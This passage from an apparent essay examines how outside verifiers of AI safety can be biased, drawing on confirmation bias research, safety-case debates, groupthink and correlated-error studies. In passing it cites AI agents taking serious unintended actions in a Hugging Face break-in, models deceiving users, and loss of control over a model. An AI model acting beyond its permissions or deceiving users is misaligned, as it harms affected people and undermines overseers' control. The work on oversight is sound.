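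Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood variable to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. He favors this approach because he thinks elected institutions should choose a society's goals, rather than a handful of experts who build their own values into the findings.

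Brown replies that hedging makes a claim more certain but less informative. "We cannot rule out that this model would deceive its users" is very likely to be true of almost any model, so it gives a regulator little help. How far to hedge depends on how much the reader needs a definite answer and how bad a wrong one would be, so the choice still requires value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly argues that advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must report their results.

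Betz's method can relieve the verifier of the largest value judgement, although Brown is right that hedging does not remove values altogether. The verifiers of the medical scanner could jointly report a 5 per cent probability of harm and add that approval makes sense only if a wrongful approval is less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. They all agree with that statement, and it leaves someone else to judge how much worse one error is than the other. Smaller value judgements would remain in the 5 per cent estimate. Betz notes that Douglas herself favours stating findings conditionally in this way, so the two sides differ less in practice than in theory.

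### Values that do not favour the developer

Haugen asked only that verifiers not favour those who have invested in the system, not that they be free of values. This condition has to apply to the reasons for a verdict rather than its effect, because every approval pleases the developer. Both verifiers of the scanner meet the condition when it is read this way.

Haugen's condition still allows favouritism in the choice of $D$. If a verifier refuses a good scanner, patients are diagnosed later and the developer loses revenue. A verifier may reasonably count both, but one who gives the revenue extra weight is favouring the developer, even if the result looks like an ordinary difference in values. The condition also applies to only one verifier at a time. A developer free to choose between these two would hire the one with the 10 per cent threshold, and the verdict would then serve the developer's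 interest even though neither verifier is partial.

Douglas calls taking a middle position value-neutral objectivity, and recommends it for some unsettled debates, though not where one side's values are indefensible, as racist ones are. It may not solve this problem, because there may be more than one middle position. The average of the two thresholds is 5.5 per cent, and the scanner passes. But if we average the two ratios, 9 and 99, we get 54, which gives a threshold of 1.8 per cent, and the scanner fails.

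### Catastrophic risk or everyday harm

Values also affect which risks verifiers look for. Several American laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. Under it, the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The harm would have to include at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

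Kalkar and colleagues object that this puts the developers' agenda ahead of harms that already occur and are much more common. A hiring program that unfairly rejected thousands of people would not meet Anthropic's criteria. In a survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need evidence about how AI affects their staff and customers, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't provide it. Two of the paper's authors organise a project for testing AI in everyday use, so they have a stake in the question, as Anthropic does.

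The case for putting catastrophe first is that $H$ is very large and the damage is very hard to undo. Victims of everyday harm can often complain or sue, and a company can correct its product, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. Evidence before release therefore matters more for catastrophic risks, and developers hold most of it. The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that AI agents can already take serious actions their developer did not intend. Kalkar and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, since they list severity and reversibility among the criteria for deciding which systems need independent verification.

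Part of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose one system causes 100 deaths a year through bad medical advice, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If the second system's chance is really one in 1,000, its expected toll is 1,000 a year, and if it is one in 100,000, the toll is 10. Nobody can currently estimate such chances to within a factor of ten. But people who agreed on the chance could still disagree about priorities, because some would consider a million deaths at once worse than the same number spread over 10,000 years.

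The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks or neglect the harms that most affect people. New York City tried to address an everyday harm with a 2021 law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to cover both kinds of risk, but while qualified evaluators are scarce, verifiers have to decide which to cover first, and an impartial verifier could choose either.

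### Who should set the threshold

Developers now set many thresholds themselves, as Anthropic does in its safety policy. They are poorly placed to set them, because a refusal costs them revenue, which gives them a reason to exaggerate $D$. Verifiers may have less to gain, but nobody elected them, and they come from a narrow social circle whose members may weigh risks alike. A bill introduced in Ohio would nevertheless let each verification organisation choose which risks it assesses.

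Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers define the risks and uses that require verification. Verifiers would then supply "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do with it. This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, and it suits a hospital choosing a scanner, which can apply its own threshold. But releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a single decision that affects people who had no part in it, so it needs one public threshold. Betz's democratic argument is a good reason for an elected body to set that threshold.

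But elected bodies cannot take over all the value judgements. Douglas points out that an outside overseer would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it. Often only the researchers know where an error could occur. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the question. A legislature could set the ratio of $H$ to $D$ for a broad class of AI systems, but it could not decide in advance how to grade every ambiguous transcript. Verifiers would still need to make those judgements and record them so that others could check them.

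## Biases in the individual verifier's thinking

Someone who grades transcripts with sensible values and no stake in the outcome can still make errors that all go in the same direction, because expectations affect what people notice and how they interpret it. The main individual biases in verification are confirmation bias, anchoring, overconfidence, the influence of irrelevant context, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. These biases are hard to spot because they resemble experience, which verifiers should use.

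### Prior knowledge and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes, and to interpret information in that light. Having a prior belief is not itself a bias. A verifier who has tested nine versions of a model knows something about the tenth and would be foolish to ignore it. Bayes's rule gives the correct way to combine such knowledge with a new result:

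$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a result is equally probable from a safe and an unsafe system, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change.

Suppose a verifier starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a system is safe, a probability of 80 per cent. Three tests then give ambiguous results, each as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. But because the verifier expects the system to be safe, they read each ambiguous transcript as mild evidence of safety and double the odds. After three tests the odds are 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. A verifier who refuses any system with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm would have refused this one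 before the tests and would now approve it, although the tests gave no evidence either way.

A sceptical colleague who started at 1 to 4 and made the opposite mistake would end at 1 to 32, so the two would be further apart after reading the same three results. This suggests a way to tell bias from the proper use of prior knowledge. People who disagree about whether a system is safe can still agree on how probable a given result would be if the system were safe, and how probable if it were unsafe. If they keep reading each new result in favour of their starting opinions, at least one of them is probably counting that opinion twice.

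Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. Suppose last year's report gave a failure rate of 2 per cent, this year's tests alone suggest 8 per cent, and a verifier settles on 4 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show whether the verifier anchored. If the old figure rests on twice as much equally relevant data, 4 per cent is right because it is the weighted average. If the old figure was a guess, or described a very different model, the verifier anchored on it.

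### Software testers and the specification

Verifiers can also confirm their beliefs through the tests they choose. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) describes two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software against a written specification. They tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. More expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), a review of such work, reports that testers run about four tests designed to show that a program works for every one that challenges it.

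Tests of specified behaviour are necessary but not sufficient, because real specifications don't cover everything a program must and must not do. For example, if a phone number field is specified only as accepting digits, a good tester also tries the plus sign at the start of an international number.

In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) investigated whether haste makes this bias worse, in an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland and three replications. In Oulu, 43 master's students designed tests for an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. One group had 30 minutes and several reminders of the time, while the other had 60 minutes without reminders. The first group felt more hurried, with a median rating of 83 out of 100 against 55. After excluding one student who produced no valid tests, the researchers had 21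 students in each group and 371 tests.

Every student covered a larger share of the specified behaviour than of the unspecified behaviour the researchers thought worth testing, even though the lecturers had specifically taught them to think beyond the specification. Time pressure made no detectable difference in Oulu, where the sample was small, but it significantly increased the bias in the pooled results of all four experiments. The results differed between sites, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

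Studies of other professions mostly find that time pressure makes people favour what they already believe. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2024 study of pathologists working with AI, cites research by Ask and Granhag in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs and less on outside information. It also cites a similar finding by Hernandez and Preston on legal judgement. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed twelve software testers for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* and found from their accounts that time pressure encouraged confirming tests and experience discouraged them.

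These findings probably understate the difficulty for AI. A music app's specification has gaps, but nobody could write even a roughly complete list of what a general-purpose model might do. A tester on a six-week contract who works through the developer's list of known risks is in much the same position as the hurried students. Using a model to design the tests may not help, since *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence of the same bias in tests that ChatGPT designed.

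### Irrelevant context

A detective investigating a burglary should take a suspect's confession into account, but a fingerprint examiner should ignore it, because it has no bearing on whether two prints look alike. Suppose the confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 and the print, judged on its own, multiplies them by 20. Together they justify a factor of 200. If the examiner hears about the confession and raises the strength of the match to 200 because of it, a court that then multiplies by 10 for the confession counts it twice and arrives at 2,000.

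Experiments show that such information does influence experts. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts prints they had earlier judged to match. This time the researchers linked the prints to the mistaken match that led to an innocent man's arrest as the Madrid bomber, which implied that these prints did not match either. According to The Psychologist, only one expert still declared a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample was tiny and the hint was strong, and the researchers called for subtler manipulations.

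A second study, *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006), was closer to ordinary work. Experts re-examined prints from their own past cases, believing the prints were new, and changed six of their earlier decisions over 48 trials. *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* reports that two-thirds of the six experts contradicted themselves. One reversal in eight is a lot for evidence that can send someone to prison, but some of the reversals may be noise rather than bias.

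Even DNA analysis, which seems mechanical, requires interpretation when a sample mixes several people's DNA. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) showed data from a criminal case already decided in court to 17 examiners who knew nothing about the case. The original analyst had known the context, according to Forensic Resources, a website about forensic evidence. The 17 examiners disagreed among themselves, and most disagreed with the laboratory's original conclusion. The disagreement among the 17 is good evidence of noise. The evidence that context misled the original analyst is weaker, because it rests on one laboratory's conclusion, and laboratories can differ for other reasons.

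AI verifiers often have more context than these examiners did. Someone grading a transcript may know which model produced it and that the model passed every earlier test. If that knowledge makes the grader lenient, a safety case that cites both the earlier passes and the new grade counts the earlier passes twice. Hiding the context is not always the right remedy, because a grader may need to know what instructions the model had to judge whether it deceived its user. Someone therefore has to decide which facts are relevant to the question.

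### Checking an AI's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether a model's answer was correct, a task much closer to AI verification. The participants were not experts. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability for each of the two possible answers, discussed the question with an AI model, and then revised their estimates. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

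The discussion raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting the model's initial answer. On average, the discussion multiplied their odds in favour of that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

The second figure does not clearly show a bias, although it resembles the doubling error in the worked example. If a source is right three times out of four on questions with two options, learning its answer should multiply the odds on that answer by 3. The participants could not know in advance which answers were wrong, so some deference was reasonable.

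The second experiment measured the effect of reading the model's answer separately from the effect of researching it. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, giving a probability before they saw the model's answer, after they read it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Reading a usually reliable answer should raise confidence in it, but good research should then lower that confidence when the answer is wrong. Participants became more confident in the model's answers after research even when those answers were wrong, including participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

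Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This is plausible because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, a translation can use and explain the grammar correctly but still have the wrong verb. But the questions the model got wrong may be the ones on which online sources are most misleading, in which case even an unbiased researcher might have gained confidence in the wrong answer.

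A comparison group of ten people did the research without seeing the model's answer. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two of them scored higher than any of those participants. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answer made the others less accurate, but it did not visibly improve their accuracy. Safety verifiers, unlike those ten, usually know the developer's conclusion before they begin, and Recchia and colleagues warn that even being able to guess a model's answer could bias the person checking it.

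### The charge against safety cases

People who write safety cases start from the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe and then collect arguments for it. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has argued that this invites confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, two posts to a system safety mailing list, reconstructs her argument as the claim that assessors who receive a safety case are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe than assessors who check whether the developer took a required set of protective measures. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. If so, the problem is widespread, since standards for railways and cars require safety cases and makers of medical devices increasingly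 need them too.

Ladkin, who taught logic at the University of Bielefeld, disagrees, partly about the term. He reserves "confirmation bias" for people who act on a belief, find that nothing goes wrong, and believe it more strongly for that reason alone. His example is a vicar who cycles too fast into a main road every Sunday and has never encountered a car. He thinks reading a safety case is different. He accepts that people may approve a case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it. He calls this a bias, but would not call it confirmation bias.

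His argument about the comparison is more substantial. Companies present the same arguments about the same equipment to aerospace certifiers, who don't call them a safety case, and to assessors who do. If the documents are the same, any psychological effect should be the same too. This is a good objection to Leveson's claim that safety cases are worse than the alternative. It doesn't weaken Hobbs's claim, because the bias could affect both kinds of assessment equally.

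Ladkin also doubts that the psychological findings on confirmation bias apply to trained people. He saw no systematic confirmation bias in how his students assessed arguments once trained, and sees none in the six to twelve professional assessors he works with. He found only one study on the question, and its results matched his impression.

Impressions are weak evidence here. The fingerprint examiners were also trained professionals, and researchers discovered their reversals by secretly giving them their own old cases. *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court* argues that expertise can even make people more susceptible, because experts learn to filter information and let past experience direct their attention. But training may well help more with written arguments than with prints, because a reader can check an argument step by step, while comparing prints depends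 largely on perception.

Assessors also cannot tell whether they are biased by examining their own reasoning, because a biased judgement feels like an ordinary one. This is why the bias blind spot is so persistent. *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* surveyed 60 software professionals and found that they were aware of confirmation bias and several other biases. But people can know that a bias exists without noticing it in their own tests, as the Oulu students showed. Assessors can reasonably trust their own judgement only if they have a record of past judgements that someone else has checked.

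Ladkin thinks it is hard to accuse people of bias if they reached the truth, which conflicts with the idea of objectivity as impartiality. But the verifier who went from odds of 4:1 to 32:1 after three uninformative results made the same mistake whether or not the system is safe.

There is very little direct evidence about safety cases themselves. Hobbs's experiment tested whether the notation that authors use affects the structure of their argument, not whether assessors reach wrong verdicts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe, but this is only one participant's anecdote. A proper test would give trained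 assessors the same evidence with a planted flaw, presented to half of them as a safety case and to the other half as a checklist, and count how many in each group found the flaw.

### Biases in an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues agree with the critics about the people who write safety cases, though not about those who assess them. They think writing a safety case is likely to involve motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want instead of towards whatever is true. Their paper includes a checklist for developers who are arguing that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The checklist covers five cognitive biases besides groupthink, which concerns teams.

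| Bias | What the authors should ask | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Have we looked for evidence against the claim, and for other readings of the evidence in its favour? | Replacing an unusually difficult test task with an easier one |
| Overconfidence | Have we compared our methods with independent baselines? | Reassessing a test after learning that similar ones missed part of a capability |
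| Anchoring | Do our first assessments still have too much influence? | Rejecting a method as too unreliable for high stakes, even though popular alternatives are no better |
| Availability (relying on what comes easily to mind) | Have we considered less obvious risks? | Including a threat that nobody in the literature discusses |
| Authority | Have we included lesser-known experts? | Lowering confidence because of a well-argued paper that few people cite |

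A safety case can go wrong even when nobody misreads a result, because a task can be too hard for failure to be good evidence of safety. Evaluators usually can't test a real cyberattack, so they use a proxy task that should require the same skills. Suppose a model without the dangerous skill fails a well-chosen task 90 per cent of the time, and a model with it fails 30 per cent of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds that the model lacks the skill from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92 per cent. If the task is so hard that a model without the skill always fails and a model with it fails 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 1.05, and a failure raises the odds only to 4.2:1.

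Both results appear in the safety case as "the model failed the task". An evaluator who expects the model to be incapable has no reason to suspect the second result, but would probably look for errors if the model unexpectedly succeeded. A hard task can still be a legitimate choice, for instance if the real attack is equally hard. The evaluator can check by asking how often a model known to have the skill would fail.

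The checklist is useful because it turns general warnings into questions about particular decisions. But Barrett and colleagues offer it as an aid and do not test whether it improves safety cases. The blind spot also limits the checklist, because authors who believe they looked for contrary evidence will tick the box. Barrett and colleagues therefore also want critics from outside the team to look for flaws.

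### Overconfidence in a chain of claims

A verifier's confidence is justified when it matches their record. About 90 per cent of the claims that a well-calibrated verifier considers 90 per cent likely turn out to be true, while an overconfident verifier is right less often. In a safety case, slight overconfidence about each claim can make the overall conclusion much less reliable than it seems.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate this with a small part of a hypothetical safety case. It claims that if a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting the model down within one more. Each step needs evidence, plus an assumption that the evidence is relevant, such as that a successful shutdown drill represents what managers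 would do under commercial pressure. With a further assumption that there are no delays between the steps, the argument has seven parts. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion requires a confidence $p$ in each part such that

$$p^7 = 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.993.$$

Suppose the verifier gives each part a 99.3 per cent chance of holding, but such judgements are right only 97 per cent of the time. The chance that all seven parts hold is then $0.97^7$, or about 81 per cent. The verifier has overestimated each part's chance by little more than 2 percentage points, but the conclusion is almost four times as likely to fail as the safety case implies.

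Few people can feel the difference between 97 and 99.3 per cent, and measuring it takes a long record. Over 100 past claims, a verifier who is right 99.3 per cent of the time would make about one mistake, and one who is right 97 per cent of the time would make about three. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Over 1,000 claims, the difference would be clear, at about 7 mistakes against 30, but nobody has checked the outcomes of 1,000 comparable claims about frontier AI.

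The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, which Barrett and colleagues don't think is exactly true, since the same staff and budget may support all three steps. But the probability of the conclusion can't be much lower than 81 per cent. If each of the seven parts has a 3 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 21 per cent, however they are related, so the chance that all hold is at least 79 per cent. If the parts tend to fail together, the chance that all hold could be as high as 97 per cent.

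A more serious objection is that this method penalises thoroughness. Each assumption an author states multiplies the score by another number below 1, so an author who leaves one out gets a higher score for a worse argument. The calculation also treats every part as essential, so adding a second kind of evidence for the same claim lowers the score when it should raise confidence. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge both problems and report that the method's inventors advise using its results to compare arguments, not as absolute probabilities.

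The numbers that go into the calculation are also uncertain. In a set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates more reproducible by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play 50 experts who revised their forecasts over several rounds. Asked whether evaluators under pressure might bias their choice of tasks, the simulated panel put the probability at 66 per cent, and the answer varied by only about 4 points over ten runs. But the same model played all 50 experts and could have made the same mistake in every role.

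## Groupthink and shared assumptions

Fifty human experts can also all make the same mistake. Colleagues talk to each other, read the same papers and use the same tools, so adding people to a panel may add little independent judgement. The best-known explanation for shared mistakes is groupthink, in which members of a close group stop examining a plan properly because they want to agree. But groups also share mistakes for other reasons, and remedies for groupthink may not help with those.

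### Janis's theory and the evidence for it

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), mainly from histories of American foreign policy. His central case was the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when President Kennedy and his advisers approved a landing in Cuba by about 1,400 exiles. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. At least one adviser who doubted the plan later regretted keeping quiet in the meetings. Eighteen months later, many of the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis much better, after Kennedy had changed how they worked and stayed away from some of their discussions. Janis blamed the process rather than the advisers' intelligence.

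According to Janis, groupthink is likely when a group is cohesive, cut off from outsiders, drawn from similar backgrounds, led by someone who makes their preferred answer known, and under stress with little hope of finding a better plan. A company's safety team in the last week before a release could easily meet all these conditions.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, assume that their cause is moral, explain away warnings and hold a low opinion of their opponents. They also censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement, put pressure on dissenters and shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few alternatives, neglects the risks of its preferred option, searches poorly for information and makes no plan for what to do if that option fails.

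Later research supports only part of the theory of groupthink. Matie Flowers found in a 1977 experiment that teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts when their leaders pushed their own views, but the teams' cohesion made no difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed historians' accounts of ten political decisions and found that faulty procedures and structures predicted symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and outside threat did not. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues helps explain the weak results for cohesion. Groups tended to decide worse when they were held together by personal liking and better when they were held together by commitment to the task.

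Janis also chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find symptoms in the failures. Roderick Kramer, who reexamined the Bay of Pigs decision in 1998 using newly declassified records, thought Kennedy's worries about domestic politics explained more than groupthink did. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms appear in many kinds of ordinary groups that don't meet Janis's conditions. The theory's claims about leaders and procedures are probably the useful part for verification. A team's closeness is weak evidence on its own that its verdict is wrong.

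### Agreement without pressure

People can also copy each other for good reasons. In an information cascade, which economists described in two separate papers in 1992, each person sees what earlier people decided but not why. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, each reviewer's own tests point to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the reviewers announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two both announce "safe", the third should agree even if the third's own tests indicate danger, because two findings outweigh one. Every later reviewer is in the same position.

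If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. A pair is wrong together with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and right together with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the eventual cascade is wrong with probability

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.49} \approx 0.16,$$

however many reviewers join it. A majority vote among eleven reviewers who worked separately would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and a much larger vote would almost never be wrong. Nobody in the cascade has given in to pressure or reasoned badly. The trouble is that after the second verdict no new evidence reaches the public. Publishing the test results along with the verdicts would solve this, which is one more cost of redacting safety reports.

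Groups that discuss a decision can also fail because members never mention what only they know. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided the same information so that each member saw only some of that candidate's merits. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups.

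Simple probability accounts for much of the tendency of groups to discuss facts that everyone knows and miss those that only one member knows. Suppose four reviewers all know the same three facts in favour of a system, and each also knows one fact against it that the others don't. Together they know more objections than points in favour, but each reviewer knows only one objection. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76 per cent. A fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, and the chance that all four objections come up is $0.3^4$, less than 1 per cent. The reviewers may therefore approve the system even if they are all willing to disagree.

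People who never meet can make the same mistake because they learned the same method or bought the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) defines an algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Over 90 per cent of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and in 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's. If such a program misjudges an applicant, one company after another may reject that person even though their recruiters have never spoken to each other. Encouraging dissent inside each company would not help, because the error comes from the shared program and not from suppressed disagreement.

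### When denial spreads

Janis described groupthink but did not explain well why one organisation faces bad news while a similar one ignores it. The economist Roland Bénabou modelled this in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013). In his model, members of an organisation receive a warning about a joint project, and each can accept it or ignore it. Ignoring it spares them the dread of failure for a while but leads them to put effort into a bad project.

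In a stripped-down version, let $a$ be the loss that someone who accepts the warning expects in any case, $k$ the share of colleagues who ignore it, and $h$ the further loss if all of them do. Let $s$ be how heavily people weigh their feelings about the future, and $c$ the eventual cost to someone of their own denial. Ignoring the warning is then tempting when

$$s(a + kh) > c.$$

With $s = 0.5$, $a = 4$, $h = 10$ and $c = 5$, the left side is 2 if nobody else is in denial, so people accept the warning. It is 7 if everybody else is, so they ignore it. The tipping point is $k = 0.6$. The same people with the same incentives could settle into either pattern.

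In Bénabou's model, denial is contagious when colleagues who carry on regardless make things worse for everyone, because the truth becomes harder to bear as more of them do it. If their persistence helps, the truth becomes easier to bear, which limits how far denial spreads. Bénabou also concluded that denial tends to spread from superiors to subordinates, because subordinates suffer more from their superiors' delusions than superiors do from theirs.

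If an engineer finds that a monitoring system doesn't work but the company will release the model anyway, the finding brings the engineer only worry. This is the situation in which denial is contagious. Bénabou illustrated this theory with cases of corporate and financial failure but did not measure quantities like $s$ in real organisations. In practice, the theory suggests that a warning is more likely to be believed where someone can act on it.

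### What ten judges are worth

Whatever makes errors shared, the effect on a panel is the same. Suppose $n$ judges estimate a quantity, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent judges would need to number only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

to do equally well. Ten judges with $r = 0.5$ are worth $10/5.5$, or about 1.8 independent ones. Hiring more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 2. Two judges whose errors really are unrelated would beat the ten, and would beat a thousand of the same sort.

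The earlier example of verifiers estimating private disclosures assumed independent errors, so averaging four estimates cut the variance from 4 to 1. If the errors correlate at $r = 0.5$, the variance falls only to 2.5. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case, not a constant bias that every judge shares.

Estimating $r$, the correlation between judges' errors, requires knowing the correct answers. The rate at which judges agree is not enough, because good judges also agree when they are right. When nobody knows the correct answers, agreement can be misleading. *Computational Social Scientists Need to Care About the Competitiveness of the AI Market* makes this point about people who label texts for research. If they share a bias, their labels together measure the source of that bias rather than what the researchers wanted to study.

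### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once hoped that teams working separately would produce programs that failed independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are in fact independent.

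Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at two universities, in Virginia and California, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

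Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on only about 126. Programs from Virginia and California also failed on the same inputs, so the overlap did not come from classmates copying each other.

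About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed neither fault on the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", which suggests that students made the same errors because they found the same parts difficult.

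The extra versions still helped. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 inputs on average. That is a nineteenfold improvement, though the figure would have been about 1 if the programs had failed independently. A majority vote among all 27 would have been right on every input, because at most eight failed at a time.

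Knight and Leveson cautioned against generalizing too far from their result, because they had studied one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated their work, which tested only whether the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems, so engineers shouldn't treat it as an axiom.

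The other obstacle was cost, which has largely gone. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. Whether AI models make the same mistakes is a separate question, but the results from the students in Virginia and California show that people who work independently can still make the same mistakes.

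### The monoculture charge

The same worry applies to people who assess AI. In September 2026, Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that evaluators and company staff share networks and ideas and risk forming a "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues likewise think a field that depends on the goodwill of a few companies is exposed to "industry and ideological capture".

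The ties between people are easy to document. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced them among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. A METR board member who had been its chief operating officer had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another group, Guidelight, had previously worked for OpenAI, a university research centre and a charity that funds work on AI risk. (Many of these organisations share funders as well, which raises questions about money in addition to ideas.)

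It is harder to say what such ties prove. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats them as evidence that evaluators aren't independent, and a commenter who agreed described evaluators and AI companies as "all the same big social cluster". Others called this guilt by association. They argued that expertise is rare, that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason, and that people who have shared a house can disagree about their work. The essay's author replied that a tie is evidence of shared views if it makes them more likely, even if it doesn't prove them. That is correct, but it leaves open how much more likely, and the research on groupthink gives little reason to think that closeness by itself does great harm.

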